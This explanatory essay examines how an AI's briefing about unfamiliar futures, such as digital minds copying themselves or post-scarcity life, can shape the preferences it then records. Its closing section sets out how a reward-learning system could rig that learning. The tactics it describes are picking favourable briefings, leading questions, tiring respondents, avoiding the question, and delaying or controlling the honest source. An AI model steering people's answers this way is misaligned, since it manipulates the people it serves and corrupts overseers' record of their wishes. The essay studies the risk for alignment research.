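# Preference shaping when AI systems explain unfamiliar futures before asking for views

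## What happens when an AI explains a future before asking for a view of it?

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want. Engineers build a system that infers what people want from their answers or behaviour, instead of giving it a fixed goal. Part of this work is elicitation, which means asking people questions to learn their preferences. This works fairly well on familiar subjects, but it is harder with futures that few people have pictured, such as a society that includes *digital minds* (minds that run on computers, whether AIs or copies of human brains, and that might have experiences) or a *post-scarcity* economy, in which machines supply material needs and nobody has to work to live. Somebody must explain such a future before asking people what they think of it, and the explanation can produce the opinion they give.

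*Preference shaping* means changing a person's preference, on purpose or not, while finding out what it is. A *briefing* is the explanation a person receives before being asked for a view. The *explainer* is the system that gives the briefing, and the *learner*, which can be the same chatbot, is the system that draws conclusions from the person's answer.

Most alignment work ignores this problem. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, observe that the field mostly treats human preferences as fixed targets to infer and optimise. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the standard methods for fine-tuning language models on human judgements. Treating preferences as fixed probably does little harm for everyday purposes, since someone who prefers short emails to long ones already did so before being asked.

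### Why people may have no view to report

Psychologists raised this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter on measuring "labile" (easily shifted) values, argues that when people do not know what they want, the questioning itself can become a major force in shaping the values they express. The chapter contrasts this with what it calls an article of faith among researchers, that people have reasonably well-defined opinions which careful questioning brings out unchanged. Questioning can confuse people and add random error, or hint at the "correct" response and add systematic error. It can also make a vague opinion look clear and coherent. This last effect is perhaps the worst for a machine that learns from answers, since a considered answer and an improvised one may look identical in the data.

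A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms when asked, rather than one they already had, but it need not be random. Fischhoff (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argues that people build specific preferences from more basic values, and that as they do so they look for cues in a world that may be helpful, indifferent or manipulative.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a political example in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). Voters elect somebody dubious, who starts doing authoritarian things. The situation has features of both tyranny, which people should resist, and ordinary democracy, in which they should wait for the next election. Armstrong offered this as a mild case, and argued that people who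 have never considered such a case have no preference about it yet. The preference they form depends on things like the order in which they hear the facts and the category the case seems to fit best.

### Two questions, four accurate briefings

Most people asked whether digital minds may copy themselves freely have no settled idea of what a copy of a mind would be, so the explainer briefs them first. The learner then infers a preference from each person's answer, such as "approves of free copying". An assistant drafts a rule based on that inference, or a developer trains the next model on the record. Unless somebody designed the record to keep the briefing, it is missing by this point, and the preference looks like a plain fact about the person.

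One briefing could start from reproduction and family:

> Most people think of having children as their own decision and would resent a government that made it for them. A digital mind cannot bear a child, but it can bring another mind into the world by copying itself. The copy would start out with its memories and then lead a life of its own.

Another could start from software:

> Anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly. A population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a lifetime as human populations do over centuries. If every copy gets a vote, a group can win elections by making more copies.

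Shulman and Bostrom supply material for both briefings. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe the speed of exact copying and the population growth that could follow. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) count freedom of reproduction among the rights that would need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities. They add that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the production. They also warn that parental instincts may be missing where firms or states make the minds. The family briefing contains no false sentence, but it omits this warning. In a footnote to the 2020 paper, Shulman and Bostrom concede that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or a second instance of the old one. Talk of children suggests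 the first reading and talk of duplicates suggests the second, so each briefing favours one answer to a question that the experts leave open.

The other question sounds more familiar. Is a life without necessary work good? Here is a briefing about drudgery:

> Many people spend their best hours on tasks they would drop tomorrow if they didn't have rent to pay. In this future, machines do those tasks. You could spend the day with your family, reading, or learning something for its own sake.

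And one about no longer being needed:

> Many people feel worthwhile partly because others depend on their work. In this future nobody depends on your work, because machines do it. You could keep working if you liked, but nothing would go wrong if you stopped.

People already feel both hope and alarm about AI and work. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports on interviews that an AI conducted with 80,508 users of the chatbot Claude in December 2025. About 11% mainly wanted AI to free their time. A software engineer in Mexico could now leave work on time and pick up the children from school. An unemployed American said that cars had replaced horses on the streets, and that people now fear they are the horses. Hope and alarm tended to occur in the same person, which suggests that neither briefing about work would need to introduce an unfamiliar feeling.

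The Anthropic study also includes most of the chain, except the briefing. The interviewer asked what AI would do for people if they could wave a magic wand, and many began with productivity. When it then asked what they hoped this would make possible, other priorities emerged. A wish to automate email became, "in actuality", a wish for more time with family. The phrase implies that the follow-up uncovered what people really wanted. It's just as possible that people came up with a deeper answer because the question asked for one, and we can't tell which happened from the transcripts alone. Anthropic does list the order of questions, hopes before concerns, as a caveat. It also writes that the interviews inform how it builds Claude, which is the last step in the chain.

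Respondents are unlikely to notice when an AI's explanation shifts their answers. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a study of AI-led opinion interviews, respondents rated the interviewer above the midpoint of the scale for impartiality. That rating measures how neutral the interviewer seemed, and answers can shift even when the interviewer seems neutral.

### Armstrong's research agenda

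The clearest early statement of the problem is the research agenda that Armstrong published in June 2019 (version 0.9) and discussed in the podcast. It aims to build a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, that adequately represents what one person wants at one time. Armstrong had co-written a proof that nobody can infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour without assuming something about how rational the agent is. So he looks for preferences in the small mental models people use to think about situations.

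A *partial preference*, in his terms, is a preference, held within such a model, between situations that differ along only one dimension. For example, someone going to a film would rather have a friend along. The model contains the film, the person and whether the friend is there, and almost nothing else in the universe affects it.

Armstrong's earlier post *One-step hypothetical preferences* puts this into symbols. A mental model has variables, and a set of states *S* fixes the values of a few and leaves the rest open. A judgement *J* compares two such sets. If *J*(*S*, *T*) is positive, the person thinks *S* is better than *T*; its size is the strength of the preference; and *J*(*T*, *S*) = −*J*(*S*, *T*). *J* is a partial function, so it may have a value for only one pair of sets. A *hypothetical* *h* is a short intervention, such as a friend's question or an item on television, that makes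 the person call up a model and judge within it. This gives a map *f* from hypotheticals to models with judgements in them. Armstrong expects *f* to contain many contradictions, because different phrasings of one issue can call up different models. In these terms, the family briefing and the software briefing are two different hypotheticals, and the definition doesn't require *f* to return the same judgement for both.

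Armstrong uses the *web of connotations* to explain why strange futures are worse than ordinary ones. People associate each concept with others that normally accompany it. "Natural" suggests healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and in everyday life it hardly matters which of these a person really cares about, because they tend to occur together. In strange situations they no longer do. If plants turned out to be conscious, for example, it would be unclear whether they were still plants in the sense people now understand. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he imagined a race of beings bred to want slavery strongly, though they do not enjoy it. Slavery as people know it is nearly always involuntary and rests on coercion, so people's intuitions about this case conflict. He considers the world of *Star Trek* ordinary, by contrast, because its writers built its dilemmas from concepts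 that today's audience already has.

The word "child" implies a new person, helplessness, years of care, and one more voter after a long delay. A copy of an adult digital mind might share only the first of these, and even that is in dispute. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a reply to Bostrom and Shulman, goes further and objects that their list adapts the spirit of human rights declarations to a world in which the underlying concepts will not survive. If that is right, the wording of a question about this future is already part of the explanation people receive.

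According to the agenda, asking people questions, the obvious way to learn their partial preferences, can also steer their thinking and create partial preferences where none existed. The more the questioner interacts with the person, the more extreme the preferences it can create, and a questioner that gains from particular answers may have a reason to do this.

Armstrong's remedy is the *one-step hypothetical*, a short question about an imagined situation that is meant to change the person as little as possible. His example is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe of them. Most people have never considered this question but can understand it immediately. A reader asked him whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people into a choice they could have made differently. Armstrong replied, "A bit of both". He expected more contradictions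 than with ordinary questions, but thought the pattern of contradictions would be informative.

### The violin

Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines a person putting a price on a small violin. In theory, the learner can ask unlimited hypothetical questions, at different times of day and in different words. The person's valuations average about 5.5, but they vary systematically with the time of day and with whether the description accurately includes the word "handmade". The learner could then use the person's own views about which of their preferences should count to help work out whether the liking for handmade things is strong and genuine or only fleeting.

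In practice the learner gets one question, or perhaps two, before the person's attitude to the violin changes and further data is, in Armstrong's word, "tainted". As a partial solution, he suggests that a learner that had watched the person value many other objects could recognise the time-of-day pattern and the weakness for certain words, and correct a single price accordingly. A commenter on the post asked whether the *first* answer is the one to distrust, since opinions usually improve with thought. That objection is fair. The example shows only that the first and later answers come from a person in different states, so a learner is mistaken to pool them as repeated readings of one quantity.

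Digital minds are a harder case than the violin. The violin's owner can name a price before anyone describes the instrument, so the learner has at least one record of the owner's view from before the explanation. There may be no such record for views on the free copying of minds. Past behaviour is also of little help in correcting for the explanation's influence, since nobody has a history of judging similar cases.

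### Short questions and long briefings

According to a footnote to the agenda, a "one-step" question may take people out of their immediate experience, as in "Imagine that you and your family are in space", but not so far that it needs a lengthy description, because hearing the description could sway them. This rule is sensible, but people may be unable to understand a radically unfamiliar future without a lengthy description.

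Suppose an AI asks people whether digital minds should be allowed to copy themselves freely, without explaining the idea first. People will answer based on whatever comes to mind, such as a robot from a film or the copying of a file, and the AI won't know which. Leaving out the explanation therefore means that other sources shape their answers instead.

Short questions can also be dangerous. Suppose an AI asks someone what they really want, they say "money", and they confirm it when asked if they are sure. The AI has barely influenced them, but maximising their money could be disastrous. To do better, it must ask about cases where money doesn't bring what it usually does, such as being rich but despised by everyone, with nothing to buy. Each case briefs the person a little, so asking about many of them amounts to a long briefing.

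The alternative is to explain properly what a copy would remember, whether it would count as a new person, who would pay for the hardware, and who would vote. People then understand the question, but they have also heard the kind of description that the footnote rules out. A two-sentence briefing has the same problem, because someone still has to choose what it says.

The dilemma is more serious for some questions than for others. The question about the Neanderthals needs only one sentence of explanation. Life without necessary work is an intermediate case, because people know holidays, retirement and unemployment, but not a society in which nobody's work is needed. Free copying is close to the most unfamiliar extreme. Armstrong is inclined to give less weight to answers about such extremes, or to avoid the extremes altogether, but this helps only as long as nobody has to make a decision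 about them.

### If values are constructed, and if they are not

Suppose first that people already have a definite but hidden preference about copying. A slanted briefing then introduces error into the measurement of that preference. The two briefings may err in opposite directions, so a learner could vary them, compare the results and hope to get closer to the true preference.

If a person forms a preference during the briefing, there is no earlier preference for their answer to misreport. Averaging answers over many briefings gives a result that depends on which briefings someone chose to include. A commenter on the agenda pointed out that once designers have fixed a learning procedure and a model of the person, no "actual preferences" remain for the AI to check itself against. Kanwal and Tran reach a related conclusion, that elicitation "is itself an intervention in preference formation",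 from experiments in which people judge a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate.

A milder form of the constructed view holds that basic values limit the preferences people can build from them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) takes this view, arguing that in new contexts people turn latent values into concrete preferences through reflection, and that a dialogue with a language model can help. On this view, some briefings are plainly bad because they lead people to preferences that conflict with what they care about most. But if someone values both family freedom and fair elections, those values may permit either answer about copying, and the briefing can then determine which one they give.

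A moral realist, who holds that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants, would object that there is a correct answer to whether digital minds may copy themselves freely. If people given the family briefing say yes and people given the software briefing say no, at least one group is wrong. On this view, a long explanation is teaching rather than contamination, and should be judged by whether it brings people closer to the truth.

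Armstrong's reply is that no realist theory provides an effective method for finding that truth, so it would be highly dangerous to design an AI on the assumption that it is discovering something. He builds his utility function openly from a small number of admittedly arbitrary choices. He also thinks the two camps would do nearly the same things in practice, at least to begin with. This seems right for the learner, which has two accurate briefings and two answers, and cannot tell from the answers which briefing taught better. The camps would disagree about how long to keep explaining. A realist has a reason to continue for as long as understanding improves, but someone who thinks the explanation is creating the preference has a reason to stop early.

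## How can an accurate explanation change the answer?

Someone has to decide what to include in any explanation, however long. As Armstrong has pointed out, honest and dishonest explainers both simplify, drop details that seem irrelevant and put the rest in some order. Each of these choices can change a person's answer even if every sentence in the briefing is true.

### Leaving things out

All of these sentences are true of a post-scarcity society:

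> You would have your days to yourself. Somebody would have to decide how to share out what the machines produce. If you disliked the decision, going on strike wouldn't help, because nobody would need your work.

Two accurate briefings can leave people picturing different futures. One that mentions only the free days leaves them picturing a long weekend, while one about sharing and strikes leaves them picturing life at the mercy of whoever runs the machines.

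True information can push people toward a worse choice, as a commenter on one of Armstrong's posts about value learning showed with a small example. A person must choose between two options. They expect option 1 to be worth 1 and option 2 to be worth 2, but the true values are 1/2 and 2/3. They are too optimistic about both but rank them correctly, so they pick option 2. Then somebody shows them many true observations of option 2 and none of option 1. Their estimate of option 2 falls to about 2/3, while their estimate of option 1 stays at 1, so they switch to option 1 and get 1/2 instead of 2/3.

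Their beliefs are now much more accurate, with the total error in the two estimates down from 11/6 to about 1/2, but their choice is worse by 1/6.

This takes only a few observations. In the example, the person's uncertainty about each option is a bell curve with a variance of 1. Suppose each observation also has a variance of 1. After *n* observations that average 2/3, the estimate for option 2 is (2 + 2*n*/3) / (1 + *n*). This equals 1 when *n* is 3, so the fourth observation changes the choice. If the person had instead seen *n* typical observations of each option, the estimate for option 1 would be (1 + *n*/2) / (1 + *n*). That is lower than the estimate for option 2 for every *n*, so equal evidence about both options would not have changed the choice.

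The same thing could happen with copying. Suppose someone overestimates how well both free copying and a licensing scheme would work, and slightly prefers licensing, which would actually work better. The explainer accurately describes how licensing offices build up backlogs and sometimes take bribes. The person now favours free copying, having heard only about the faults of licensing.

The example was chosen to produce this result. If a person had started with the options in the wrong order, equally one-sided evidence could have corrected it. Someone who had to live with option 1 would also soon learn how good it was and, on the same assumptions, return to option 2 after about three tries. Opinions about digital minds aren't corrected this way, because nobody lives with the result before the learner records the answer.

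### Order

The order of an explanation can affect people's answers even when nothing is left out. An explainer might say "A copy of a digital mind might be able to suffer" and "With enough hardware, somebody could make thousands of copies quickly". People who hear about suffering first may think of the thousands as possible victims, while people who hear about the numbers first may already be worrying about how the copies could affect elections by the time suffering comes up.

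That is a guess about how people would react, but economists have found something similar when valuing wildlife. They use *contingent valuation*, which means asking people how much they would pay for something that has no market price, such as the survival of a species. Samples, Gowen and Dixon (1986), in *The Validity of the Contingent Valuation Method for Estimating Non-Use Components*, surveyed 113 undergraduates at the University of Hawaii. On average, the students said they would pay $36 to preserve humpback whales and $58 to preserve all endangered plants and animals, so the figure for one species was 62% of the figure for all of them. The economists suggest that people have a rough budget for such causes and give a large share of it to whichever cause comes up first.

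The paper reports no comparison group that heard about a different animal first, and students in Hawaii may simply be fond of humpbacks. Samples and colleagues also cite a study of tax forms on which Americans could donate to wildlife. The study estimated that adding one more cause to the form would cut the average wildlife donation by 70%. These were actual donations, but the estimate comes from a correlation.

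If the budget explanation is right, an AI that briefs each person on a single issue could distort the priorities it records. If it explained ten issues about digital minds to ten groups of people, one issue per group, it could record ten different top priorities.

### Names and analogies

Someone without a job in a post-scarcity society could be described as retired, unemployed or at leisure. Each term is accurate as far as it goes, but each brings its own web of connotations, in Armstrong's phrase. Retired people have usually earned their rest, for instance, and unemployed people are usually looking for work.

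Analogies do this more openly. Copying a digital mind is like birth in that it may add a person to the population, like immigration in that the newcomer is already an adult, and like printing in that it can be done ten thousand times. People who hear the comparison with immigration will probably think about housing and jobs, and may conclude that the government should set a quota, as governments do for immigration, even though the explainer never mentioned quotas. Nearly every analogy is true in some respect, so checking briefings for truth won't rule out many analogies.

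Naming who is involved can also change people's answers. Some of the best evidence on unfamiliar subjects comes from research on nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) done when most people had barely heard of it. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, cite an experiment by Schütz and Wiedemann in which people's view of the risks depended on whether the text said the field was made up of multinational companies or small and medium-sized ones. Whether the text promised health, economic or environmental benefits made no significant difference.

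Those people may not have been making a mistake, since who makes a technology could be evidence of how carefully they will handle it. Similarly, "a digital mind copies itself" and "a company copies a digital mind" could describe the same event if the company owns the hardware. The wording affects the answer, but it also suggests who is in control, which people are right to care about.

### Vivid details

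> An old baker might still wake at four every morning, though nobody needs him to bake.

> Some older workers could experience a reduced sense of purpose.

Both sentences describe the same possible cost of a life without necessary work, but most people will probably remember the one about the baker. An explainer can therefore mention every cost and benefit, give them equal space, and still favour one side by describing individual people for that side and only general categories for the other.

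Kahan and Rejeski report an experiment from April 2008 in which researchers gave 1,600 Americans one of four invented newspaper stories about nanotechnology. Of these participants, 85% knew little or nothing about the subject. Every story contained the same box, with a short definition of nanotechnology and balanced paragraphs on its risks and benefits. Only the headline and the first and last paragraphs differed, emphasising consumer goods, government monitoring of industrial pollution, business opportunities in cleaning up the environment, or defence against biological and chemical weapons. The researchers then asked about the risks and benefits of nanotechnology in general.

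On a six-point scale, where higher numbers mean more risk relative to benefit, the average rating was 3.06 after the story about consumer goods and 3.26 after the one about weapons. The rating was higher after the weapons story even though that story presented nanotechnology as a *protection* against danger. The researchers suspect that vivid threats such as a biological attack made people anxious, and that this anxiety affected how they judged nanotechnology. The difference is small, and they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. But if they are right, a story about regulators catching a dangerous group of copied minds could make digital minds look more dangerous, even if its author meant to reassure people.

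The choice of story made more difference to some groups' answers than it did on average. The researchers had measured whether people favour clear lines of authority (hierarchical values) or equality (egalitarian values), and whether they put individual interests first (individualist values) or collective ones (communitarian values). Among white men with hierarchical and individualist values, 49% agreed that the risks were likely to be large after reading about consumer goods, and 62% after reading about pollution monitoring. Among egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 60% and 59%. Fewer than 80 of the hierarchical, individualist white men read each story, so their percentages are imprecise, but the difference matches the researchers' prediction that people who admire commerce would dislike the story about regulating it.

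The researchers' predictions for the other two stories failed. They expected the story about green business to reassure both camps, but it reassured neither. They expected the weapons story to divide people with hierarchical values from people with individualist ones, and it didn't. Presentation clearly affected people's responses in this experiment, but specialists in the subject could not predict how.

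### Questions treated as settled

An explainer can build many assumptions into a question without making a claim that anyone could check, because a question is neither true nor false. "How many copies should a digital mind be allowed to make each year?" implies that somebody other than the digital mind decides. "When should a copy get the vote?" implies that it should get one. "What would you do with your time if you didn't have to work?" implies that your income is safe.

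An explainer can also treat a policy as the natural consequence of a fact. Kahan and Rejeski describe an experiment in which people with individualist values received scientific information about global warming. Some read that nuclear power was a possible solution, and others read that the solution was stricter anti-pollution rules. Those who read about nuclear power were more likely to accept the science. Those who read about stricter rules were less likely than individualists who had received no scientific information to believe that warming was happening, caused by humans and dangerous.

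This is a very clear case of presentation changing a belief, because the best remedy for warming has no bearing on whether the planet is warming. Something similar could easily happen with digital minds. If a briefing assumes that any AI with experiences will get a vote, people who dislike the idea of AIs voting may become less willing to accept that an AI could have experiences.

### One balanced text, opposite conclusions

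The shaded box in the newspaper stories came from an earlier experiment, which tested the balanced text by itself. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) surveyed 1,862 Americans in December 2006. About 1,500 read only a two-sentence introduction to nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on potential benefits and one on potential risks, in random order. Everyone then said whether the benefits would outweigh the risks, on a four-point scale where higher numbers favour the benefits.

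| Group | Introduction only | Introduction and balanced text |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The groups moved apart, but the overall average stayed the same. A learner that checked only the average would detect no influence from the briefing. The shifts are small, and the researchers used one-sided statistical tests, which more easily count a difference in the predicted direction as significant. Still, the groups had started close together, and a text that most readers would call fair moved them apart.

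The text may have been less balanced than it looks. It illustrated the benefits with stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and better sunscreens, but it described the risks as "concerns" and as things "thought" to be harmful. It also put consumer goods first, and in the later experiment the story about consumer goods appealed to some groups far more than others. So we can't tell from the experiment how much of the disagreement people brought with them and how much came from the choice of examples.

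Kahan and colleagues tested the idea that people would view nanotechnology more favorably as they learned about it. Polls had made this look likely, and in this survey too, 81% of those who already knew something about nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks. But the same people also worried less about mad cow disease and private gun ownership, which knowing about nanotechnology can hardly explain. People who worry little about such things are probably also more likely to read about new technology. The published version of the study, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), likewise finds no support for the idea. An AI should be equally careful about generalizing from people who already have views on digital minds. They chose to read about the subject, and others may think quite differently once they understand it.

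Of the people who had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, 87% gave an opinion after the two-sentence introduction, although the survey instructions were to skip any question they were unsure about. This is consistent with many of them forming their opinion on the spot.

The same team found the split again in a second experiment, though this was not an independent replication. The team also attributed the arguments to fictional experts whose values readers could guess. When an expert who seemed to share the reader's values argued for the position the reader would normally resist, and an expert with opposing values argued for the other, the usual pattern reversed. When the experts' values had no consistent connection with their positions, the polarisation disappeared. The identity of the explainer can therefore change the answer even when the arguments stay the same. These experiments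 did not use chatbots, but people may well have ideas about the values of the company that built one.

### Corrected mistakes

Information should sometimes change people's minds. If someone wrongly thinks that a digital mind takes nine months to copy, their view of free copying should change when they learn that it doesn't.

Samples, Dixon and Gowen (1985), in *Information Disclosure And Endangered Species Valuation*, separate two ways in which information could change what people would pay to save an animal. It could change how much the animal matters to them compared with money, or it could change how much good they think their money would do. In their experiment, groups given different amounts of information about humpback whales differed in what they would pay, but only at the 0.20 significance level, meaning that a difference that large could occur by chance up to one time in five if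 the information had no effect. In a second task, people divided a fixed sum among funds for different animals, and information about the animals' physical characteristics and endangered status clearly affected the split. The effect of endangered status looks like a correction, because knowing that a species is close to extinction tells donors where money is urgent, but the effect of physical characteristics is harder to classify.

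Blomquist and Whitehead (1998), in *Resource quality information and validity of willingness to pay in contingent valuation*, offer a simple model of what a correction does. A person's perceived quality of a wetland is

*q* = *βθ* + *δI*

where *θ* is its true quality, *β* reflects what the person already knew, *I* is the information in the survey and *δ* is the effect of that information. Someone who has heard only that mosquitoes breed in wetlands has a *β* below 1 and underrates them. Someone who has heard that the slightest disturbance would be a disaster has a *β* above 1 and overrates them. Accurate information raises the first person's estimate and lowers the second's, so both end up closer to *θ*. Claims that people don't believe have no effect, so *δ* is zero.

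One rough way to recognise a correction is to check whose answers change. A correction should change people's answers according to the mistakes they had made, and barely change the answers of people who had made none. A vivid story or a loaded name could change answers whether or not people were mistaken.

The wetland experiment doesn't fully separate the two. Each household read about one of four wetlands in Kentucky that a mining company might dig up, and the analysis covers 379 responses. Blomquist and Whitehead found that information about quality affected what people would pay, and concluded that it makes answers more valid. But they measured quality from the text itself, counting the species it mentioned and adding points for things like flood control. The marsh scored 7 and the cypress swamp 18. The higher-scoring wetlands therefore had longer lists of attractions, and people may have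 been responding to the lists. The researchers also assumed that people had underrated three of the four wetlands, instead of asking them.

Several studies have found that extra information did not change people's answers. Trout anglers, for example, gave much the same answers however a survey described a trout management programme, probably because they already knew about trout. This fits the idea that people are easiest to influence on the subjects they know least about, and digital minds are an extreme example of such a subject.

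### From whales to digital minds

Biologists can measure the *θ* in the wetland model, but only some parts of the briefing on digital minds have a *θ*. How fast somebody could copy a mind is an engineering question. Whether life without work makes people miserable is partly a factual question, and studies of retirement and unemployment give some evidence. But people don't agree on whether an exact copy is a new person. If someone changes their mind about free copying because the explainer called the copy a child, we can't say that the briefing corrected a mistake or that it caused one.

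Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare this kind of measurement to architecture, which builds something, rather than archaeology, which uncovers what was already there. They propose a "building code" of guidelines against faults in the construction, and say that the code should depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. An AI predicting a referendum on copying should study people who have heard what voters will hear, including slogans. An AI helping to write the law has a reason to give respondents a better explanation, but they will then no longer represent the public, most of whom have not had that explanation.

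*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes one attempt to put the code into practice, with two managers of oyster habitats. Their answers seemed free of the prominence effect, a bias in which people give too much weight to the most important attribute. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only two people, both experts on oysters.

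There is also some doubt about what the wildlife surveys measure. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that the dollar amounts are better understood as expressions of attitude than as economic preferences. The gap between what people say they would pay and what they give supports this view. In the studies that Samples and colleagues reviewed, people said they would pay about $6 a year on average to preserve a single species, but actual donations through the wildlife boxes on tax forms came to 22 cents per eligible donor. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, attribute much of the problem to surveys that demand more thinking than people can realistically do. Those surveys asked about animals and rivers, but someone who says they would let digital minds copy themselves may likewise be expressing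 warmth towards families, and might not accept the consequences for elections.

We can't tell from these experiments how large the effects would be for digital minds, or how long they would last. The explanations also didn't adapt to the reader, as a chatbot's can. But it seems likely that a briefing on digital minds could also push different people in opposite directions. This is a problem for Armstrong's suggestion that a learner could recognise a person's known weaknesses and correct their answer for them. To correct for a briefing on free copying, the learner would need to know how that person reacts to that specific text. Even after measuring their subjects' values, the nanotechnology researchers got half of their predictions wrong.

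## When does a learning system gain by steering the answer?

The researchers who wrote the nanotechnology texts had nothing to gain from either answer, but an AI might benefit from one of them. Suppose an AI asks people about the copying of digital minds and then must carry out the policy they choose. Free copying takes almost no work, while licensing requires an office, inspectors and an appeals process. If the developer rewards the AI for satisfying the preference it has recorded, the AI scores better when people say they want free copying.

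*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of such cases. "Online" here means that the system learns its goal while pursuing it, so it can affect the human feedback that sets the goal.

### Histories and learning processes

In the model, a system takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this *n* times. The full record, *a*₁*o*₁…*a*ₙ*o*ₙ, is a complete *history*, *h*ₙ. A *policy* *π* gives the probability of each action after any partial history. An *environment* *μ* gives the probability of each observation. The system doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior *ξ*, which assigns a probability to each one. In a briefing, the actions are explanations and questions, the observations are the person's replies, and the environment includes whatever determines how the person would respond.

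A *reward function* *R* gives every complete history a number. Programmers normally supply it, but here the system has to learn it. A *learning process* *ρ* is a rule that turns a history into probabilities for the possible reward functions:

*P*(*R* | *h*ₙ, *ρ*)

This definition is very permissive. It counts both "ask the person and adopt the answer" and "write down a goal and adopt it" as learning processes. The history includes the system's own actions, so those actions can affect which reward function it ends up with. Two further definitions restrict this.

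A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines how probable each reward function is, and the history serves only as evidence about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule *η* such that

*P*(*R* | *h*ₙ, *ρ*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *η*, *μ*) × *P*(*μ* | *h*ₙ, *ξ*)

where the sum runs over all environments *μ*.

A process is *unriggable* if the system can't change the reward function it should expect to end up with. Write *e*(*h*ₙ) for the average of the possible reward functions after history *h*ₙ, weighted by their probabilities. From any partial history *h*ₘ, the quantity

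Σ *P*(*h*ₙ | *h*ₘ, *π*, *ξ*) × *e*(*h*ₙ)

must then be the same for every policy *π*, with the sum running over all complete histories. If it varies with the policy, the process is *riggable*.

An unriggable process still allows learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, compares this learning to looking at a coin that somebody has already tossed. Looking takes you from 50–50 to certainty, but you can't expect in advance to become certain of heads. You could expect that if you were allowed to turn the coin over before looking.

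### Asking a parent

The paper's main example is a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer. Banking is the easier goal, so the banker reward function is worth 10 to the child and the doctor one is worth 1. Whether asking a parent is a good way to learn depends on what the parents would say.

Suppose the parents always agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely answers. The process is uninfluenceable because there is a fact about what the parents think, and asking either of them reveals it.

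Suppose instead that each parent's answer is independent of the other's, so all four combinations have a probability of 1/4. The child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so the process is unriggable. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because no *η* can fit the case where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the child becomes certain of the banker reward function while this case is still possible, so *η* would have to assign it "banker" for certain. If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", *η* would likewise have to assign the same case "doctor" for certain.

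If the child *knows* that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, and gets a reward of 10 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father.

The child would ask the mother even if doing so lowered the reward by 1 point under both the banker and doctor reward functions. The child would still get 9, although asking her would now be the worse choice under both. Armstrong and colleagues prove that one can always relabel a riggable process's reward functions so that the system's best policy is certain to do worse, under every one of them, than some other policy. This never happens with an unriggable process.

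### Two briefings as two parents

Return to the two briefings on copying, and let free copying be worth 10 to the system and licensing 1. Suppose that 80% of people favour free copying after the family briefing and 30% after the software briefing. (These percentages are made up.) The system's expected reward is

- 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 with the family briefing
- 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 with the software briefing

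So the system does better with the family briefing. The calculation doesn't include what people thought beforehand, so the result would be the same if nearly all of them had started out opposed to free copying. The system would still do better with the family briefing, by 4.2 to 3.7, even if that briefing took 4 points' worth of extra effort.

Suppose each respondent has a definite answer they would give after the family briefing and a definite answer they would give after the software briefing. If the share saying yes is 50 percentage points higher after the family briefing, then at least half of the respondents would say yes after that briefing and no after the software one. The system can discover which briefing leads these people to which answer, but that doesn't determine which answer it should adopt.

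Choosing between briefings is only one way to steer the answer. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists others in a footnote. A system could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, use ambiguous words or leading questions, or pick hypothetical scenarios that bring out the response it needs.

It could also avoid asking. In the same paper, an agent is undecided between two goals, baking cakes and killing people, and gives each a weight of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it has worked out that people would answer "cake" if it asked. Asking commits it to cake, for a reward of 1. If it doesn't ask, it can cause three deaths and count each at half value, for a reward of 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. An AI that foresaw a vote for licensing might likewise do better by never raising the subject.

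A system can also steer the answer by choosing when to stop explaining. *Learning and manipulating learning* uses the riddle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI that asks a guard at random and adopts the answer has an unriggable process, though the answer may well be false. Working out which guard is honest and adopting only that guard's answer is riggable, though it sounds more careful, because an AI that expects an inconvenient answer can put off becoming sure which guard is honest, or use the delay to get control of the honest guard.

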